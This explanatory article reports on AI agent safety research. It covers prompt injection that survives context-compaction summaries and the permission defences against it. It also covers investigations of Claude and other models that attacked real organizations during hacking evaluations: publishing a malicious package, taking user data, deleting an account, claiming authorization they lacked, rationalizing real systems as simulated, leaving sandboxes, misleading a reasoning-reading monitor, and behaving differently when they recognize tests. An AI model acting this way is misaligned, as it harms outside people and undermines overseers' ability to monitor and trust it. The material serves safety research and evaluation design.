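When a conversation gets too long for a model, the software has a model summarize the earlier part and continues from the summary. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,108 such automatic summaries in two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In every case, the software inserted the summary as a user message, so text from documents and attackers can end up in a message meant for the user's own words.

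Progent, a defense for AI agents, reads the user's message and writes a list of permitted actions before the agent acts. Suppose a user asks a banking assistant how much they spent in March. One transaction contains an instruction to pay an attacker, and Progent blocks the payment because the user only asked a question. A summary of the conversation then records the blocked payment as unfinished work. At the next request, Progent treats the summary as the user's message and permits the payment.

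Fei and colleagues showed that the position of the summary causes the failure. When they placed summaries in the user's position, the new permissions named the attacker's account in 16 of 30 cases. When they supplied the same text as a tool result, the permissions named it in none of 28 cases. They had modified Progent to write new permissions for each request, whereas the original writes them once per session. The change was reasonable, because the assistant completed the second task in only 7 of 60 cases with fixed permissions, compared with 41 of 60 after the change.

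When newer models wrote summaries, they often flagged injected instructions but rarely flagged false data. In one test, the user had already stated whom to pay, and an attacker's notice gave a different account number but contained no instructions. Permissions based on the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when one model wrote them and 59% when another did, while permissions based on the user's own words never allowed it.

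A theorem in the paper explains why a better summary can't fully solve this. Let p be the probability that software allows an action based on a genuine record, and q the probability that it allows one based on a forgery. If the software sees only text, without reliable information about who wrote it, then

> p − q ≤ d,

where d is the total variation distance between the texts it receives in the two cases. If d is 0.1 and the software accepts 95% of genuine records, it must accept at least 85% of forgeries. If a forgery looks exactly like a genuine record, d is zero and the software accepts both equally often. The same limit applies to the forged bill.

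To fix this, the researchers attach a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives and keep the message unchanged. The software that writes the permissions receives all the tagged messages in order, or nothing if any are missing or altered. The assistant can still read the summary. No attack succeeded in 40 attacked runs, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

The tag proves that a message came through the user's channel. A web page that the user pastes into a message gets the same tag as the user's own words, and so does a false statement that the user or operator believes.

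## Agents told they were in a simulation when they were not

An operator can unknowingly give an agent false information about its surroundings. In 2026, Anthropic mistakenly told Claude models in several hacking exercises that they had no internet access. They did have access, and in four incidents models broke into the systems of real organizations unrelated to the exercises.

The exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Anthropic runs them before release to find out how capable a model is, so it switches off the filters that normally block hacking. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises. Neither company noticed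 it at the time.

Anthropic began its search after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that some of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. On July 30, after reviewing 141,006 runs, Anthropic reported three incidents. That search had missed some transcripts, and in a fuller assessment on September 9, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January. It found no others of similar severity in a wider search of about 481 million transcripts.

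### Two assumptions behind a harmless test

Such an exercise can't hurt outsiders if its environment is isolated or if the model leaves real systems alone. Harm requires both assumptions to fail, so a designer could count them as two layers of protection.

Anthropic had hardly tested the second layer. It had never given a model a hacking exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and could not be solved within its intended limits. Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer, the configuration of the environment.

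The two assumptions also weren't independent, because a mistake about the first layer weakened the second. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access because it thought the network was closed. The network was actually open, so that statement gave the models a reason to treat the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

An agent can break the isolation. OpenAI's models got out by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, whereas the Claude models used a connection that was already open. Bloem and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a coach who can escape a promise by injuring a player.

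### How the models handled the evidence

The four incidents comprised seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

| Model | How it described its targets | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Parts of a simulated internet | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and entered one company's database |
| Internal research model | Other competitors' targets in a replica of the internet, and later a real company | Broke into one outside system, then stopped |
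| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company that belonged to the exercise | Took user data and, in at least one run, deleted an account |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Machines connected with the exercise | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's private information |

Mythos 5 considered early on that its surroundings might be real, and wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because it didn't recognize the authorities that had certified the websites, and partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. The certificates were genuine and the year was correct. People use a model after its training data end, so a date later than any in the data is normal in real use.

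When security companies' scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 described them as scripted actors in the exercise. By then it explained nearly every observation as part of the simulation, so further evidence could hardly change its conclusion.

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognize the evidence, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each tool output from the run by itself. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as probably coming from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly described the evidence as real after only 1% of its actions, described it as simulated after 72%, and didn't address the question after the rest. Part of this gap may come from the question itself, since only the copies had to consider whether the system was real. But the tool outputs were accurate, and the model misinterpreted them, as the software did with the information it received in the Tempe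 crash.

The internal research model tested more thoroughly whether the internet was real. It ran experiments while searching for its assigned target, which had shut down automatically after 24 hours, and wrongly concluded that it was in a complete replica. Fresh copies of the model classified 66% of the evidence from this period as real, compared with 31% in the original run. Much later, the model found a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it.

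Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. The fictional company in its exercise had nearly the same name as a real one, and the model recognized that the company it had found was real. Asked follow-up questions at various points in the attack, it said the company was real 89% of the time, but it also claimed to be authorized 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had authorized it, the model always conceded that no one had. The prompt had not stated which systems were in scope, so the model treated any system it could reach under the right name as a permitted target.

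The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target and recognized that the task had become impossible. It tried to end the exercise, but a second misconfiguration made the command fail, and it tried seven more times during the run. Largely because of these attempts to stop, Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the others, though it has also studied this one less closely.

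### Replaying decisions with different evidence

A transcript shows what a model wrote before it acted, but not whether different evidence would have changed what it did. Anthropic investigated this by resampling, which meant cutting a transcript off shortly before a decision, changing something in it, and letting the model continue many times from that point. When a replay lasted several steps, another Claude model simulated the responses of the outside systems.

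| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet is real | Said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but went outside the exercise as often as before (about 45%) |
| Mythos 5 | Added a plain statement that the host is on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% |
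| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company is years old | Engaged the company in 67%, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | Engaged it in 23%, almost always only to read |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note prohibiting access | Never engaged it |
| Internal research model | None | Stopped within ten actions in 5.5% |
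| Internal research model | Replaced the real company's name with a fictitious one | Never stopped |
| Internal research model | Inserted into its reasoning that the situation is real | Always stopped |

Signs that the internet was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote but not its actions. If it had gone ahead mainly because it thought the internet was simulated, weakening that belief should have made it more cautious, but only an explicit statement did. Opus 4.7 responded to evidence about permission, which fits its original mistake.

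Given the 5.5% figure, the internal research model's decision to stop looks like luck. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every later stretch of ten actions, it would have needed about 120 actions for a 50% chance of stopping. Anthropic points out that successive decisions may be correlated, in which case the model could have continued indefinitely. But when the researchers gave the model a permitted way to give up, it always took that option within four turns of finding that its original target was gone.

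The timing of a reminder also mattered. In replays, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before the decision, in 40% when three of the model's own turns came in between, and in none without a reminder. A sentence at the start of a run with nearly 2,000 actions may therefore have little effect by the end.

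Anthropic now wants evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". A misconfigured network can't make the instruction false, but the instruction works only if the model keeps following it. Anthropic also asks evaluators to verify before every evaluation that the model is isolated from the internet, and to confirm that the task has a solution.

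The replays begin in the middle of a run, so the model's earlier actions are still in the transcript and may encourage it to continue. The simulated responses may be unrealistic, and language models did most of the grading. These weaknesses make the individual percentages less reliable than comparisons between versions of the same transcript.

### Why Anthropic revised its first explanation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a test). On this reading, the models were doing their assigned task but had been given a false description of their surroundings. Anthropic also found it encouraging that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped.

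By September, the company regretted making strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributes the incidents to the misconfiguration and two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when that could cause harm.

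The resampling and the comparison with fresh copies support this revision, and the follow-up questions add some evidence. Shortly after Mythos 5 settled on its plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of its answers, but by the time it published the package, it did so in almost none. Anthropic also found that the model acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when told its answer was private, and 13% otherwise.

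It is harder to establish whether Mythos 5 misrepresented its conclusions. The researchers used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 19% of the actions where the model explicitly called its surroundings simulated, one tool's output indicated that they were real. These tools can invent things, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. It found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, and reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

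Mythos 5's training may partly explain why it behaved worse than other models. Anthropic trained one version with some exercises that rewarded accepting an obstacle instead of getting around it, and another without them. Employees found the version without the exercises more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version of Mythos 5 trained with more of these exercises averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

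Most of the evidence about the four incidents comes from Anthropic, whose models caused them. The company has published a transcript of the Mythos 5 run and signed an agreement with METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, for an outside investigation. For an initial eight weeks, METR gets access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. METR's president, Chris Painter, also testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September, stressing that policymakers need reliable information about what AI systems have done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

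### A test in which the internet access was intentional

Mythos 5 also misbehaved in a test without the false statement about internet access, which suggests that the statement was not the whole problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, deliberately gave models internet access in one of its hacking tests. According to UK AISI, models took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs.

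In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project run by a real person, whom it referred to as a persona. AISI's researchers said in August that they didn't yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later replayed this run with simulated responses. They edited the summary the model used as its record of earlier work, adding up to 16 details indicating or stating that the project's maintainer was a real, uninvolved person. After about four edits, Mythos 5 more often than not said, when asked, that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every replay. When they also added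 a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one plain statement stopped the upload. Where the information appeared may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the most recent output, whereas AISI edited a summary of earlier work. Anthropic's scope reminders also worked best when they were recent.

Six of the seven models in the AISI comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Still, the result is a reason not to judge an agent by interviewing it, because an agent that describes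 its situation correctly may not act accordingly.

### When the reasoning misleads a monitor

Anthropic also checked which of its safeguards would have caught the first three incidents. The filters on its public models would have ended each run almost immediately, but the description of a hacking exercise is enough to trigger them, so they can't be used when running one. New monitors that block attempts to leave a test environment caught the behavior reliably.

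A third kind of monitor, a language model that reads transcripts afterwards and looks mainly for sabotage but also for unusually reckless actions, would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning described the environment as simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

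Hiding the reasoning from the monitor isn't a complete solution, because the monitor would then have missed the incident with the internal research model. The monitor flagged nothing in the messages, tool calls and results, and would have caught the harm only because the model noticed it and wrote about it in its reasoning. A designer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and respond if either run raises an alarm, though this would probably produce more false alarms.

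### Replications with newer models

To compare more models, Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents. One was a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Another set of scenarios gave models ordinary programming tasks that they could complete only by testing or breaking the boundary of their sandbox, the closed environment they work in.

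| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 in the hacking exercise, but no better than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The improvement was more consistent in the sandbox test. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, although Sonnet 4.6 tried more often according to Anthropic's own figures.

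Anthropic cautions that these rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment, because an automated auditor ran the scenarios and tried to provoke bad behavior. It adds that nobody knows how often impossible tasks or unclear permissions occur in real use, and that the auditor's design may also affect how the models rank.

The most serious doubt arises because, in every run with a severely harmful action, the model had described the situation as fake in some way. Mythos 5 described the whole environment as fake in 76% of such runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but described the people as bots or actors. The models were right that the situation was fake in these tests, but not in the incidents.

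### From test results to real use

A test result applies to real use only if the test inputs are representative of the real ones. For an agent that can recognize tests, this condition is hard to meet, because any sign that gives the test away is itself a difference between the two. Suppose a model treats its surroundings as a test in a share s of its runs. If it acts harmfully in a share p of those runs and a share q of the others, its overall rate of harmful behavior is

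> sp + (1 − s)q.

How often a model believes it is in a simulation may differ between tests and real use, even if that belief affects its behavior in the same way in both. For example, a model might act harmfully in 40% of the runs it considers simulated and never otherwise. If it recognizes 80% of tests, its measured rate of harmful action is 32%. In real use, the rate would be 0.4% if it mistook 1% of runs for simulations, but 20% if it mistook half of them. The incidents show that models make this mistake, but not how often.

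A model can also look safer than it is if it recognizes tests. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, but misbehaves in 10% of other runs. If it suspects a test in 95% of test runs, its measured rate of misbehavior is 0.5%. If it suspects a test in only 5% of real runs, its rate there is 9.5%, or 19 times as high.

The AISI experiments showed signs of this second pattern. Opus 5.5 was the only one of the seven models that never attacked. After reading its reasoning, Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that part of its advantage over earlier Claude models may come from its greater awareness that someone might be testing whether it acts as intended. That awareness generally led models not to attack. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of these replays because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

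The calculation assumes that a model's view of its surroundings is separate from its decision to act. If a model calls its surroundings fake to justify something it was already going to do, every harmful run will contain such a statement, whether the run is a test or real. The resampling suggests that Mythos 5 sometimes did this. It is therefore only mildly reassuring that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 caused severe harm only after calling their environment simulated. Anthropic hasn't repeated its detailed analysis on these replications to find out which explanation is right.

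Training may make models more likely to mistake a real environment for a simulation. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that is unsure may lean toward concluding that it is in one. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that a website or application was simulated. The model was right that it was simulated, but Anthropic still considers the behavior worrying because a model may not be able to tell reliably when its surroundings are real.

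Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behavior in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model has recognized the simulation. They point out that some models also describe real use as a simulation. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) argues that the test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The designer then relies only on the environment's isolation and has to verify that it holds, including against a model that tries to break out.
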